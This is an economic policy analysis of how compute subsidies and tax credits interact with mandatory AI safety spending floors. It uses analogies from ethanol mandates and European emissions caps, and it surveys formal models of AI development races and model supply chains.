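The same safety credit adds much more safety compute per dollar when a developer already exceeds the legal floor. Suppose a developer would choose 0.4 units of safety compute alongside 1 unit for capabilities. Its safety share is almost 29 percent, so a 25 percent floor doesn't bind. If its demand for each kind of compute is separate and unit-elastic, a 30 percent safety credit raises its safety compute to 0.571 and leaves capabilities compute at 1. Each dollar of credit buys an additional dollar of safety compute, four times as much as under the binding floor.

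The two policies are substitutes for a developer just below the minimum. A developer that would choose 0.3 units of safety compute without either policy has a safety share of 23 percent. The floor alone raises its safety compute by 0.025 units, and the credit alone raises it by 0.129. Together they also raise it by 0.129, because the credit takes the developer past the minimum, where the floor has no effect.

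The government could therefore limit the credit to safety compute above the minimum. The developer that starts at 0.4 would still go up to 0.571, at less than half the public cost, and a developer that only meets the minimum would get nothing. But this would not help a developer that struggles to reach the minimum.

A floor set as a fixed amount does not rise with the developer's capabilities compute. If the law requires 0.25 units of safety compute however large the developer is, another unit of capabilities compute still costs 1, and the developer buys 1 unit. A 30 percent safety credit pays the developer 0.075 but changes neither quantity, because the whole credit goes to safety compute it had to buy anyway. A 30 percent credit on all compute raises capabilities compute to 1.429 and leaves safety compute at 0.25.

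This assumes that the developer can raise money for any worthwhile project. If it instead has exactly 1 to spend, the fixed floor leaves 0.75 for capabilities. The safety credit frees another 0.075, all of which also goes into capabilities compute.

### Whether public money counts towards the floor

A grant for safety research may not increase safety spending if the developer can count it towards its legal minimum. Suppose the minimum is $2.5 billion and the government gives the developer a $0.5 billion safety grant. If the grant counts, the developer adds $2 billion of its own, and total safety spending is $2.5 billion, the same as without the grant. If the grant doesn't count, the developer still has to spend $2.5 billion of its own money, and the total is $3 billion.

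The second rule guarantees that the grant adds the full $0.5 billion to total spending only when the floor binds. A developer that would have spent $2.8 billion anyway can accept the grant, cut its own spending to $2.5 billion and stay within the law. The total is again $3.0 billion, but the grant has added just $0.2 billion.

With a percentage floor, the law also has to say whether the grant counts toward total research spending. Suppose the developer spends $7.5 billion on capabilities, so that a 25 percent floor requires $2.5 billion for safety. If the law includes the grant in total research spending but not in safety spending, the developer must raise its own safety spending to $2.67 billion, $167 million more than if it had declined the grant. Leaving the grant out of both figures avoids this.

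Tax credits raise the same question, because the law can count safety spending before or after the refund. Suppose the floor is $2.5 billion and the credit is 30 percent. If the law counts spending before the refund, a developer can meet the floor by spending $2.5 billion, and it gets $0.75 billion back. If the law counts spending after the refund, the developer needs to spend $3.57 billion to reach $2.5 billion after a $1.07 billion refund.

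Counting safety spending after the refund also stops the safety credit from making capabilities compute cheaper. In the earlier illustration, the developer would have to spend 25 percent of its own money on safety. The full price of capabilities compute would stay at 1.333 and the quantity at 0.75, while safety compute would rise to 0.357. This matches the amount of safety compute under the 30 percent credit on all compute, with 30 percent less capabilities compute and a quarter of the public cost.

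Such a rule measures money, so a developer could still meet it by overpaying for compute. A floor in chip-hours can have the same effect as this rule if each chip-hour that receives a 30 percent credit counts as only 0.7. Neither version helps when the credit covers all compute, because the credit then lowers the developer's own spending on both kinds of work in the same proportion.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a tax credit with a maintenance-of-effort rule that would be weak in the first year of a spending floor. A developer that the law forces to raise its safety spending from 5 percent to 10 percent would exceed its previous year's spending without choosing to do more for safety.

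While the floor binds, adding a safety credit makes it slightly less attractive to relabel capabilities compute as safety, even though each relabelled unit counts towards the floor and earns the credit. With the 25 percent floor alone, a developer that relabels one unit avoids buying 1.333 units of real safety compute. A 30 percent safety credit lowers the price of that compute, so the saving is worth only 0.933. The relabelled unit also earns 0.3 in credit, for a total gain of 1.233. Once the developer has met the floor, relabelling more compute earns only the credit.

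### Ethanol tax credits on top of a fuel mandate

American fuel suppliers once faced this combination. Since 2005, the Renewable Fuel Standard has required them to blend a minimum amount of biofuel, and until the end of 2011 a tax credit also paid them for each gallon of ethanol they blended. *The Law of Unintended Consequences* (de Gorter and Just, 2007) analyzes what the credit does once the mandate binds.

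In their model, drivers pay a weighted average of the two fuel prices. If ethanol must make up a share α of the fuel, the blend costs

α × (price of ethanol) + (1 − α) × (price of gasoline).

A credit on ethanol lowers the average price of blended fuel, so drivers buy more of it. With a required ethanol share of 10 percent, nine of every ten extra gallons are gasoline. If the law instead fixes the number of gallons of ethanol, all the extra fuel is gasoline, and the credit doesn't change the amount of ethanol used. The first case corresponds to a safety floor set as a share, and the second to one set as a fixed amount.

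De Gorter and Just also simulated the removal of a 51-cent credit, using figures for the 2006 market. Without a mandate, ethanol use fell from 6.7 billion gallons to 0.7 billion. With a binding mandate of about 7 percent, it fell by only 28 million gallons out of 10 billion, while gasoline use fell by 374 million. Under the mandate, then, the credit added about 13 gallons of gasoline use for each gallon of ethanol. At 51 cents on every gallon blended, taxpayers would pay about 57 cents for each extra gallon of ethanol without the mandate and roughly $180 with it.

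The pair later published the share case in *The Economics of a Blend Mandate for Biofuels* (2008) and reported in *The Social Costs and Benefits of Biofuels* (2010) that the result also holds for renewable electricity. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, similarly called the ethanol credit "largely unneeded" alongside the mandate and put its cost at $5.4 billion in 2010, according to *GAO says VEETC, RFS duplicate efforts to stimulate ethanol* (Jessen, 2011).

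The law states the American biofuel mandate in gallons, but regulators enforce it as a percentage. *The Biofuels Blueprint* (Gerveni, Hubbs and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) divides the target volume by its forecast of petroleum fuel sales. A refiner that sells more gasoline than expected owes more biofuel that year, but the EPA can return to its preferred volume when it sets the next percentage. An AI regulator could do the same. If it wanted $2.5 billion of safety research and expected $25 billion of total research, it would set the floor at 10 percent. Suppose a subsidy then raised total research to $30 billion. Safety research would rise to $3 billion, but the regulator could bring it back to $2.5 billion the next year by lowering the floor to 8.3 percent.

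Fuel markets also provide some measured evidence. Refiners prove compliance with tradable certificates, which they can earn by blending biofuel or buy from others. Irwin, McCormack and Stock (2020), in *The Price of Biodiesel RINs and Economic Fundamentals*, start from this formula for the price of a biodiesel certificate:

(biodiesel price − 0.927 × diesel price − tax credit) / 1.5, or zero if that is negative.

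The 0.927 adjusts for biodiesel's lower energy content, and each gallon of biodiesel generates 1.5 certificates. If biodiesel costs $3.50 a gallon and ordinary diesel costs $2.00 (invented prices), a certificate is worth $1.10 without a tax credit and $0.43 with the actual credit of $1 a gallon. A fuller version of the formula, which allows for uncertainty about future prices and about whether Congress will renew the credit, closely matched actual certificate prices from 2011 to 2018.

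So a credit on top of a binding mandate mostly makes compliance cheaper, as with the fall from 1.333 to 1.233 in the compute example. Gerveni and colleagues find that certificate costs pass through fully to wholesale fuel prices, so cheaper certificates should mean cheaper fuel. The evidence that drivers then buy more gasoline is less direct and depends on estimates of how sensitive they are to price.

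The one direct measurement of who gained from the ethanol credit comes from a time when the mandate wasn't binding. Suppliers were already blending more ethanol than the law required, so certificates were worth almost nothing. In *Who did the ethanol tax credit benefit?*, Bielen, Newell and Pizer compared futures prices for delivery just before and just after the credit expired. They found that ethanol producers received about 25 cents of the 45-cent credit and may have passed 5 cents on to corn farmers. Fuel blenders probably kept most of the rest, and there was no sign that motorists benefited. This fits the prediction that a credit supports ethanol when the mandate isn't binding, although de Gorter and Just expected competition among blenders to pass the whole credit on to producers.

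### A renewables quota under an emissions cap

In Europe, the overlapping policies were a cap on carbon emissions and a minimum share of renewable power. Companies need a tradable permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the cap limits the number of permits. Böhringer and Rosendahl (2009), in *Green Serves the Dirtiest*, studied the effect of adding the renewables quota to a cap that already binds.

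The quota brings in more wind and solar power, so fossil fuel plants sell less and need fewer permits. The price of permits falls until companies use all of them again, so total emissions stay the same. Cheaper permits help the dirtiest plants most, because they need the most permits per unit of electricity.

In a simulation of the German electricity market, the cap cut emissions by 25 percent. Adding the quota raised the renewable share from 13 to 23 percent and lowered the permit price from €20 to €8 a tonne. Plants that burn lignite, the dirtiest fuel, produced 17 percent more than under the cap alone, while output from the much cleaner gas plants fell by almost half. The cost of meeting the climate target doubled from €1.1 billion to €2.2 billion. Böhringer and Rosendahl (2011) later found substantial extra costs for the whole EU power sector too.

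Something similar could happen to a safety floor if developers could trade their obligations. Suppose the law requires 10 units of safety compute across the industry, and a publicly funded laboratory provides 4 of them and sells the certificates for those units to developers. Developers then have to provide only 6, so the total is still 10, and the certificates are cheaper. The developer with the most capabilities compute saves the most, because it owes the most safety compute.

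Under the European emissions cap, at least the harm stayed constant. A safety floor doesn't limit capabilities compute, so a subsidy can increase it along with safety compute. A cap on capabilities compute would work more like the emissions cap. As long as it was binding, cheaper chips could not lead to more capabilities research, though they could make it more profitable.

### Where fuel and compute differ

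Ethanol powers a car, so drivers get some value from the money they spend on it. In de Gorter and Just's 2006 simulation, ethanol cost 73 cents a gallon more than gasoline, so a blend with 7 percent ethanol raised the price of fuel by about 5 cents, or 3 percent of the gasoline price. If a developer gets no benefit from the safety compute it pays for, a 7 percent floor makes its capabilities compute 7.5 percent more expensive. A safety floor is therefore a heavier burden than a fuel mandate with the same percentage, and offsetting it takes a larger subsidy.

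That difference shrinks if safety work also improves the product. If a developer values each dollar of safety compute at 60 cents, a 10 percent credit on all compute cancels a 25 percent floor. A government that sets the credit at 25 percent because it assumes safety work is worthless to the company would then pay for additional capability research.

Supply also differs, because ethanol comes from corn and gasoline from oil, while safety and capabilities compute use the same chips. If chip makers can't expand production, a subsidy may raise prices more than quantities. A developer that fears losing a race may also respond less to price than a driver does.

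De Gorter and Just call the ethanol credit pure waste because the government wanted people to use less oil. Many governments that subsidise compute want more of it, so they see the extra capabilities compute as a benefit. Böhringer and Rosendahl similarly describe the extra €1.1 billion as the price of whatever else the renewables quota achieves, such as energy security, and suggest that targeted research subsidies would be a cheaper way to promote new technology. But people who support a safety floor because they want to slow capability research have good reason to oppose a general subsidy that cancels the floor's effect.

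### Why a government might still combine them

The pessimistic results depend on the floor staying the same when the subsidy is introduced. In the compute example, a government that introduces the 30 percent safety credit can also raise the floor from 25 to 32.3 percent. The full price of capabilities compute then stays at 1.333, the developer is no worse off than under the original floor, and safety compute rises from 0.25 to 0.357. With a 30 percent credit on all compute, the floor could rise to 47.5 percent without raising that price or leaving the developer worse off, and safety compute would reach 0.679.

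A tax credit that lowers the cost of biofuels to consumers can help the EPA justify a higher mandate. Since 2023 the agency has had wide discretion over the required volumes, and consumer cost is one of the factors it must consider. In March 2026 it set increases for biomass-based diesel that farmdoc daily (2026) describes as unprecedented, and a new tax credit was available for the same fuel. The timing doesn't show that the credit led to the increases.

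The new credit generally pays between 20 cents and $1 a gallon, with higher rates for fuel with lower emissions (Coppess and Chen, 2026, *The Clean Fuel Production Tax Credit (45Z); Introductory Discussion*). Even if the mandate fixes the number of gallons, the credit can influence how producers make them. A safety credit could similarly pay more for work that a developer publishes or lets outsiders replicate. Under a binding floor, this might achieve more than paying the same rate for every chip-hour.

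A subsidy can also ease the burden of a spending floor on small companies. Suppose every developer gets a full refund on its first $2 million of safety compute. Under a 25 percent floor, a laboratory with $8 million to spend could buy $6 million of capabilities compute and $2 million of safety compute without the refund. With the refund, it can buy $7.5 million of capabilities compute and $2.5 million of safety compute. A developer with $8 billion gets the same $2 million, which raises its capabilities compute by 0.025 percent.

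The usual alternative is to exempt small companies, as American fuel policy does for small refineries that can show hardship. The required work then either doesn't happen or falls to someone else. Gerveni and colleagues explain that the EPA's percentage formula leaves expected exemptions out of the fuel total, which raises the percentage for everyone else. The rule issued in March 2026 also shifts 70 percent of the 2023 to 2025 exemptions onto other companies, according to *Rewriting the RFS Playbook* (Hubbs and Irwin, 2026). With a subsidy, the small laboratory does the safety work itself and taxpayers pay part of the cost.

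A subsidy can also make a spending floor easier to enact. Bielen and colleagues note that what particular groups gain or lose helps determine whether a policy is enacted and survives. In the compute example, a developer that gets a 25 percent credit on all compute loses nothing from a 25 percent floor, so it has much less reason to fight the law. Taxpayers could buy the same amount of safety compute without a floor, but a floor keeps the work inside the companies, where researchers have access to unreleased models.

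A government could tax the activity it wants less of instead of subsidising the safety work. Cui, Lapan and colleagues found in *Welfare Impacts of Alternative Biofuel and Energy Policies* that a fuel tax combined with an ethanol subsidy comes close to the best policy for the American economy. The equivalent for AI would be a charge on capabilities compute that pays for safety compute. The fuel result doesn't carry over directly, because the largest gains came from better terms of trade, particularly in oil. Developers would also presumably resist a charge more than a spending floor with a refund.

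A subsidy that helps a spending floor pass can be hard to remove later. The Government Accountability Office accepted that the ethanol credit had been necessary while the industry was building its first plants. But some form of federal tax credit had supported ethanol since 1978, and the last one continued for six years after the mandate began. Corn ethanol now benefits from both a mandate and a credit again (Taxpayers for Common Sense, 2026). A legislature could write the law so that a 25 percent compute credit falls by 5 points a year, which would raise the full price of capabilities compute in steps from 1 to 1.333. But developers would then have a reason to lobby for an extension every year, as the chip industry is doing now.

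## How competition between developers changes the result

The developer in the compute example had no rivals, so it responded only to the price of compute. In a race, a developer also considers how its compute compares with its rivals', and a policy aimed at one company changes what the others do. Nearly all the evidence on this comes from formal models, and their results differ on whether competition makes developers more or less careful.

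### Two developers and one prize

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built the model that bears most directly on compute subsidies. Each developer buys compute at a price r and divides it between performance and safety. Its performance p and safety s are

p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α / p^θ.

Xp is a developer's capabilities compute, Xs is its safety compute, and A and B measure how productively it uses each. The exponents α and β determine how fast results grow with compute. With an exponent of 0.5, four times the compute gives twice the result. θ is the safety tax. If θ is 1, a system that performs twice as well is half as safe for the same safety compute. If θ is negative, better systems are easier to make safe. The performance formula follows measurements of how neural networks improve with compute, but there is much less evidence for the safety formula.

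A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance, so with two developers it is p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Safety is expressed as odds, and a developer avoids disaster with probability s / (1 + s). If s is 4, that is 80 percent. Jensen and colleagues consider two versions of the danger. Either every developer can cause a disaster, in which case two developers at 80 percent give a 64 percent chance of avoiding one, or only the winner can. The winner receives a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster. If there is one, nobody gets the prize and every developer loses an amount d. In the first version, a developer's expected payoff is

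(chance of no disaster × chance of winning) − (chance of disaster × d) − r × (Xs + Xp).

The equations have no neat general solution, so the researchers solve them by computer. The program starts from a guess, finds each developer's best response to the others, and repeats this until no developer wants to change its choice. The researchers tested their claims by running the program at many chosen parameter values. The claims held at all of them, but the researchers did not prove the claims.

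The contest has consequences even without the danger. The next two calculations use only the contest part of the model. If there are two identical developers and β is 0.5, each spends an eighth of the prize on compute, whatever compute costs. If a subsidy then halves the price for both, each buys twice as much compute, but their chances stay at 50 percent and their profits don't rise, because the whole subsidy goes to the extra compute.

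A spending floor that covers both developers also leaves their chances equal. If a 25 percent floor covers only one of them, perhaps because the other is abroad, the covered developer buys about 25 percent less capabilities compute, as in the earlier example. Its chance of winning falls to 46 percent, and its rival hardly reacts. A 25 percent credit on all its compute makes the chances even again, so combining the floor with the credit could make sense for a government that wants safety work without reducing its developer's chance of beating a foreign rival.

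### When cheaper compute makes every developer less safe

Jensen and colleagues' first result is that, for identical developers, dearer compute raises safety only if θ is greater than α/β. Substituting the performance formula into the safety formula shows why:

s = (A / B^θ) × Xs^α × Xp^(−θβ).

If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by c, its safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). In the paper's illustration, α and β are both 0.5, so more compute raises safety when θ is below 1 and lowers it when θ is above 1. With θ = 2, doubling all compute multiplies the safety odds by 0.71, which lowers an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster to 74 percent. With θ = 0.5, the same doubling raises that 80 percent chance to 83 percent.

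Developers also change how they divide their compute, which weakens the effect. The table shows the model's solution for two identical developers when the price of compute halves. The settings are invented, with either developer able to cause a disaster and d and B both set to 1. A is 5.4 in the first case and 62 in the second, so that both cases start equally safe.

| Safety tax θ | Price of compute | Total compute (index) | Share for safety | Chance of no disaster |
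|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 40% | 90.7% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 188 | 47% | 89.6% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 25% | 90.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 199 | 23% | 91.7% |

The share of compute that developers put into safety moves in the opposite direction from actual safety. With the high safety tax, developers see the danger growing and raise that share, but not enough to make up for the stronger systems. A 45 percent floor would bind before the subsidy but not after it, even though the danger has grown. With the low safety tax, a 24 percent floor would start to bind just as systems became safer.

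If a floor binds both before and after the subsidy, the safety share stays at the floor and the simple scaling rule applies. Suppose the floor is 50 percent, θ is 2, and a subsidy doubles everyone's compute. Each developer's safety compute doubles, but its safety odds fall to 0.71 times their previous level. The government would have to raise the floor to 61 percent to restore the original odds. So a subsidy and a floor can be complements in producing safety compute even while the subsidy makes the systems less safe.

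Nobody knows whether the safety tax is above the turning point. Jensen and colleagues think a substantial tax is probably more likely, but they also cite a study in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew. The turning point may be low. If safety research uses compute less effectively, with α at 0.25 and β at 0.5, cheaper compute reduces safety whenever θ is above 0.5.

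### Subsidising one developer

A government could also give cheap compute to only one developer. In the model, a large enough subsidy of this kind brings the chance of disaster as close to zero as the government likes, provided the developers would lose something in a disaster. The favoured developer gets so far ahead that its rivals can't seriously compete, so it can stop worrying about performance and put its cheap compute into safety.

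Unless the safety tax is low, subsidizing one developer's compute reduces safety at first, and safety recovers only once that developer's advantage is overwhelming. A government that plans a huge subsidy but runs out of money halfway could end up with a more dangerous race than it started with. The safety gain from a huge subsidy also depends on the prize having a fixed size. If a better system is worth more to its owner even when no competitor is close, the leader has a reason to keep improving performance, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their result then no longer strictly holds.

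Suppose the government can afford only a moderate subsidy and one developer is better at turning compute into performance. In the paper's example, that developer is twice as good, and the subsidy halves the recipient's price. If the safety tax is high, subsidizing the stronger developer is better, because a wider lead reduces the pressure to cut corners. If the safety tax is low and either developer can cause a disaster, subsidizing the weaker one is better, because both are willing to invest in safety as long as neither falls far behind. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing the stronger developer is better whenever θ is above −1, which includes every case in which performance makes safety harder.

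These comparisons assume that somebody gets the money. At the highest safety taxes in the illustration, the best policy is to subsidise nobody.

Subsidising the safety-conscious developer is only sometimes the better choice in Jensen and colleagues' model. They define a safety-conscious developer as one that believes safety is hard to achieve. Subsidising this developer is better if only the winner can cause a disaster and the other developer thinks safety is trivially easy. If their beliefs are closer, subsidising either one may be better. When either developer can cause a disaster, even a large difference in beliefs doesn't determine which one it is better to subsidise.

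Under a second definition, the safety-conscious developer is the one that expects to lose more from a disaster. Subsidising the less worried developer is then better under many settings. The worried developer won't compromise much on safety even when it is behind, but the less worried one will, so giving the latter a lead removes its reason to cut corners. This is an uncomfortable basis for industrial policy, and it would also give developers a reason to look reckless. The model leaves out that incentive because it assumes everyone's characteristics are known from the start.

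Some experimental evidence supports the idea that trailing developers take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 experiment with a simple race game, found that a player's position in the race and the opponent's behaviour both affected how much risk players took. But these findings are exploratory, and a disaster in the game hurts only the player who took the risk.

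### A floor that makes labs race faster

Jensen and colleagues let developers choose how much to spend on safety. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) instead fixes the safety share and asks how much of the rest developers put into capability research. Gan can then impose a minimum safety share and see how developers respond.

In the model with competition, three labs race through a takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that finishes a year before a rival has 2.5 times the rival's chance of winning the market. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. As in Gan's model of a single developer, each lab initially uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research and 5 percent for safety. The race takes 18 months and the probability of catastrophe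 is 75 percent. Both are illustrative figures from the AI Futures Project.

To see why the labs go so fast, Gan calculates how much a month's delay would have to reduce cumulative hazard, the monthly risk added up over the whole period, before a lab would accept it. A lab waits only if the reduction is at least 0.083. Impatience accounts for 0.0025 of that, indifference to the harm a lab's own speed does to its rivals for 0.005, and fear of losing the contest for 0.075. If a rule bound all the labs together, a reduction of just 0.0025 would be enough to justify the delay.

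If the law requires every lab to give 25 percent of its compute to safety, the labs raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving nothing for customers, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 53.6 percent. If they had kept capability research at 50 percent, the model's equations imply it would have fallen to about 46 percent. The increase in capability research therefore cancels roughly 8 of the 29 percentage points by which the requirement would otherwise have reduced the probability. If the labs chose their speed jointly under the same requirement, the probability would be 4.1 percent.

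This response is so large in large part because the model assumes that customers bring the labs no income, so the labs lose nothing by abandoning them. Real companies need revenue, and the customer minimum that AI Futures Project suggests would forbid them from abandoning customers. In Gan's model of a single regulated lab, by contrast, the regulator decides where the safety compute comes from. Taking it from customers, mostly early on, cuts the probability from 75 to 51 percent without changing the pace of capability research.

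A compute subsidy raises the risk of catastrophe in the racing model, because capability depends on the amount of compute a lab has, while safety knowledge depends on the share it gives to safety. If a subsidy doubles every lab's compute and the shares stay the same, the takeoff period shrinks from 18 months to about 14, leaving less time to learn how to make the systems safe, and the probability of catastrophe rises to a little over 81 percent. These figures follow from the paper's equations and its results for a higher research share. The harm would be smaller if extra chips also sped up safety research, as they do in Jensen and colleagues' model.

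Subsidies that help new labs reach the frontier could also speed up the race. With two labs, each gives 11 percent of its compute to capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four, each gives 95 percent, and the probability rises to 81 percent. These figures are based on the assumption that the number of labs doesn't change the industry's total danger at a given research share. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates.

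In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that choose how fast to develop AI while the level of AI that society can safely handle rises at a fixed rate. Faster safety progress makes it easier for the companies to sustain a slower pace. But racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can. In this model, a safety spending floor that sped up safety research would help, but the companies would still need a reason to trust each other to slow down.

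### A model provider and the firms that build on it

Competition looks much less harmful further down the supply chain. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) considers one provider that sells access to a language model and several competing firms that build it into their products. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give bad legal advice about cancellations. These mistakes cost the agencies money, so the agencies have their own reasons to prevent them.

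The provider collects n units of safety data, including one unit that it has from the start, and each firm collects k units of its own. The firm's data suits its product better. The provider's data is therefore worth only n^ρ to each firm, where ρ is between 0 and 1, and a firm's total safety is k + n^ρ. With slightly simplified notation, the firm chooses k to minimise

D / (k + n^ρ)^h + λ × k.

The first term is the profit it loses to accidents, where D is the size of the potential loss and h is how quickly data reduces it. The second is the cost of its own data at λ per unit. The firm keeps buying until another unit saves exactly what it costs:

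h × D / (k + n^ρ)^(h + 1) = λ.

The left side depends only on total safety. Each firm therefore has the same target, k_m = (h × D / λ)^(1 / (h + 1)), and buys whatever the provider hasn't already supplied:

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ).

Suppose k_m is 10 and ρ is 0.5. If the provider invests 25, its data is worth 5 and each firm adds 5. If it invests 64, its data is worth 8 and each firm adds only 2. Total safety is 10 in both cases. Crowding out is complete until the provider's investment reaches 100. At 144, the provider's data is worth 12, the firms add nothing, and total safety rises to 12.

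Crowding out can make safety less expensive. With 20 firms, the provider's extra 39 units replace 3 units at each firm, or 60 in all, so the industry gets the same safety with 21 fewer units. But if a government pays for those 39 units to make products safer, they will be no safer than before.

The next table applies Tsoy's formulas to several policies. It assumes equal bargaining power, 20 firms that pay a flat subscription, D = 100, h = 1, and a cost of 1 per unit of data for everyone. The percentages are rounded, and "public cost" uses the same units.

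| Policy | Provider's investment | Each firm's investment | Total safety | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 37.5% subsidy for the provider | 64 | 2 | 10 | 24 |
| 71% subsidy for the provider | 144 | 0 | 12 | 102 |
| 31% subsidy for the firms | 12 | 8.5 | 12 | 52 |
| Provider must invest at least 64 | 64 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Firms must reach total safety of 12 | 25 | 7 | 12 | 0 |
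| Provider must invest 64, and firms get the 31% subsidy | 64 | 4 | 12 | 24 |

While the firms are still investing, a subsidy raises total safety only if it goes to them, because it raises their target. Once they have stopped, only the provider's investment matters, so the subsidy should go to the provider. The provider earns its fees partly by saving the firms money on safety, so when a subsidy makes the firms' own data cheaper, the provider cuts its investment from 25 to 12.

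A minimum for the provider has the same weakness as a subsidy for the provider, and a minimum of 64 is too low to change the total. The combination in the last row is more useful. It produces no more safety than the subsidy for firms alone, but it costs the public less than half as much because the provider has to supply data that the firms would otherwise have bought with public money.

A minimum for the firms works if it is above 10, but adding a subsidy to it usually achieves nothing. Suppose the firms must reach 12 and get 20 percent off their data. Their own target is then about 11.2, which is below the minimum, so the total stays at 12, as it did with the fixed amount of ethanol. A very strict minimum can make the whole product unprofitable, and then the firms stop using the model or the provider leaves the market.

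Tsoy finds that downstream firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the others, so each tries to be safer than its rivals. Competition doesn't always increase safety, because it also reduces the profits that pay for it. The provider may invest too little, since it receives only part of the benefit. Moving some of the existing liability for accidents from the firms to the provider wouldn't change this, because the provider would charge higher fees.

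The model explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. It covers frequent, fairly small mistakes that more data can reduce, and it assumes that extra safety data doesn't make the product less useful.

### When a weak safety rule backfires

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a similar supply chain and reach a more worrying conclusion. A provider builds a general model and chooses its level of safety. A specialist then adapts the model and can make it safer. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product, and each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds.

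With all cost and revenue parameters set to 1 and the revenue split equally, the provider raises safety to 0.25 without regulation. The specialist adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the law requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly less than the safety level it already had. The provider stops investing, because the specialist will have to reach 0.49 anyway, and the provider's profit rises to 0.245. The specialist makes the whole investment and is left with a profit of 0.005, just enough to stay in business. The product ends up at 0.49, less safe than with no rule. With the equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 lowers it by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that every version of this one-dimensional game in which the two companies share revenue has some weak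 minimum that lowers safety.

The remedy is to regulate both companies. If the provider has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both would have liked to invest more, but neither could trust the other to do the same. This may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

A spending floor would probably avoid the problem, although the paper doesn't cover one. Suppose the specialist must pay for at least 0.3 of additional safety, however safe the provider's model already is. The provider can no longer leave its share of the work to the specialist, because the specialist's contribution doesn't depend on what the provider does. The provider still invests 0.25, so the total rises to 0.55. This makes a spending rule more robust here than a rule about results, although spending rules have many weaknesses.

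A legal safety minimum doesn't backfire in Tsoy's model as it does in Laufer and colleagues' model. Tsoy attributes this to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and to their not modelling downstream competition and bargaining directly. Two differences seem to explain most of the result. One is how the downstream company behaves without regulation. Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds 0.25 to whatever level of safety it receives, so a provider that invests less gets a less safe product and less revenue. A legal minimum removes that penalty. Tsoy's firms already make up any shortfall to reach their own safety target, so a minimum below that target gives the provider no new opportunity to invest less.

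The models also differ in when the companies settle the price. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on how to share revenue before anyone invests, and the provider then ignores the specialist's costs. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate after the provider has invested, so a provider that leaves more of the work to its customers has less to sell them and earns lower fees.

### Rewards and penalties during a race

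In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) return to the race but simplify each developer's choice to safe or unsafe. Safe developers pay for precautions and advance one step per round. Unsafe developers advance s steps (s > 1), but may lose all their gains in a disaster. The simulated population has 100 developers, who tend to copy those that do better rather than calculate a perfect strategy.

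With a large enough prize, the probability of disaster p determines which of three situations arises. Unsafe developers progress s times as fast but keep their gains only with probability 1 − p, so unsafe development is better for the group as a whole if s × (1 − p) is greater than 1. If s is 1.5, this is true when the risk is below 33 percent. Above 78 percent, the risk is high enough that developers choose safety without encouragement. Between 33 and 78 percent, everyone would be better off if all developers were safe, but they drift towards being unsafe.

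Han and colleagues then let safe developers respond to their rivals' behaviour. A safe developer can slow down a rival that was unsafe in the previous round, for example by reporting it or refusing to work with it, or speed up a safe one by sharing staff or knowledge. Either action also slows down the developer that takes it.

Penalties work over a wider range of speed losses to the developer using them than rewards do. If penalties are strong enough to stop an unsafe rival completely, they favour safety throughout the middle zone, even if the punisher must also stop. Rewards help only when they speed up the recipient by more than they slow down the giver. In one of the paper's examples, a reward slows the giver by 1.5 steps and speeds up the recipient by 3. The paper's formula implies that rewarding developers can then withstand competition from unsafe ones at risks above 44 percent, rather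 than 78 percent. But safe developers do better by accepting rewards and never giving any, so those that give them remain rare.

When the risk is low, very efficient penalties can suppress fast development that would have benefited everyone. Rewards don't have this effect, so Han and colleagues consider them the safer choice when a technology's danger is still unknown. They consider penalties the stronger choice when the danger is clearly high.

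The developers themselves apply and pay for these incentives, so this is not a comparison between safety subsidies and enforced floors. A government could keep paying rewards that no developer would offer voluntarily, which would remove the model's main argument against rewards. The rewards also go only to developers that have just acted safely, whereas developers can use Jensen and colleagues' subsidies as they like. This makes the rewards more like contracts that exchange cheap compute for safety.

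### The assumptions behind the disagreement

| Model | Who loses from a disaster or accident | What wins the competition |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Every developer | Performance |
| Gan | Every lab | Arriving first |
| Han and colleagues | The unsafe developer | Speed |
| Tsoy | The firm whose product fails | Lower costs, including fewer accidents |
| Laufer and colleagues | Nobody directly; a safer product earns more | No rivals at the same stage |

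Competition improves safety in Tsoy's model because safer firms are more competitive. In the three race models, precautions reduce a developer's speed or performance, and rivals gain from its caution. In two of those models, a disaster also harms careful developers, so caution only partly protects them. Cheaper safety data therefore makes Tsoy's firms safer, while cheaper general compute in a race can leave all developers in the same position with more powerful systems.

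Frontier developers are in both situations. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic sells its models to firms that will complain about bad legal advice, and it also races to build the next model. Tsoy's assumptions fit failures like bad legal advice fairly well. The race models seem to fit a loss of control over AI better, because customers can't easily tell which developer is less likely to cause one, and the victims would include people who aren't customers.

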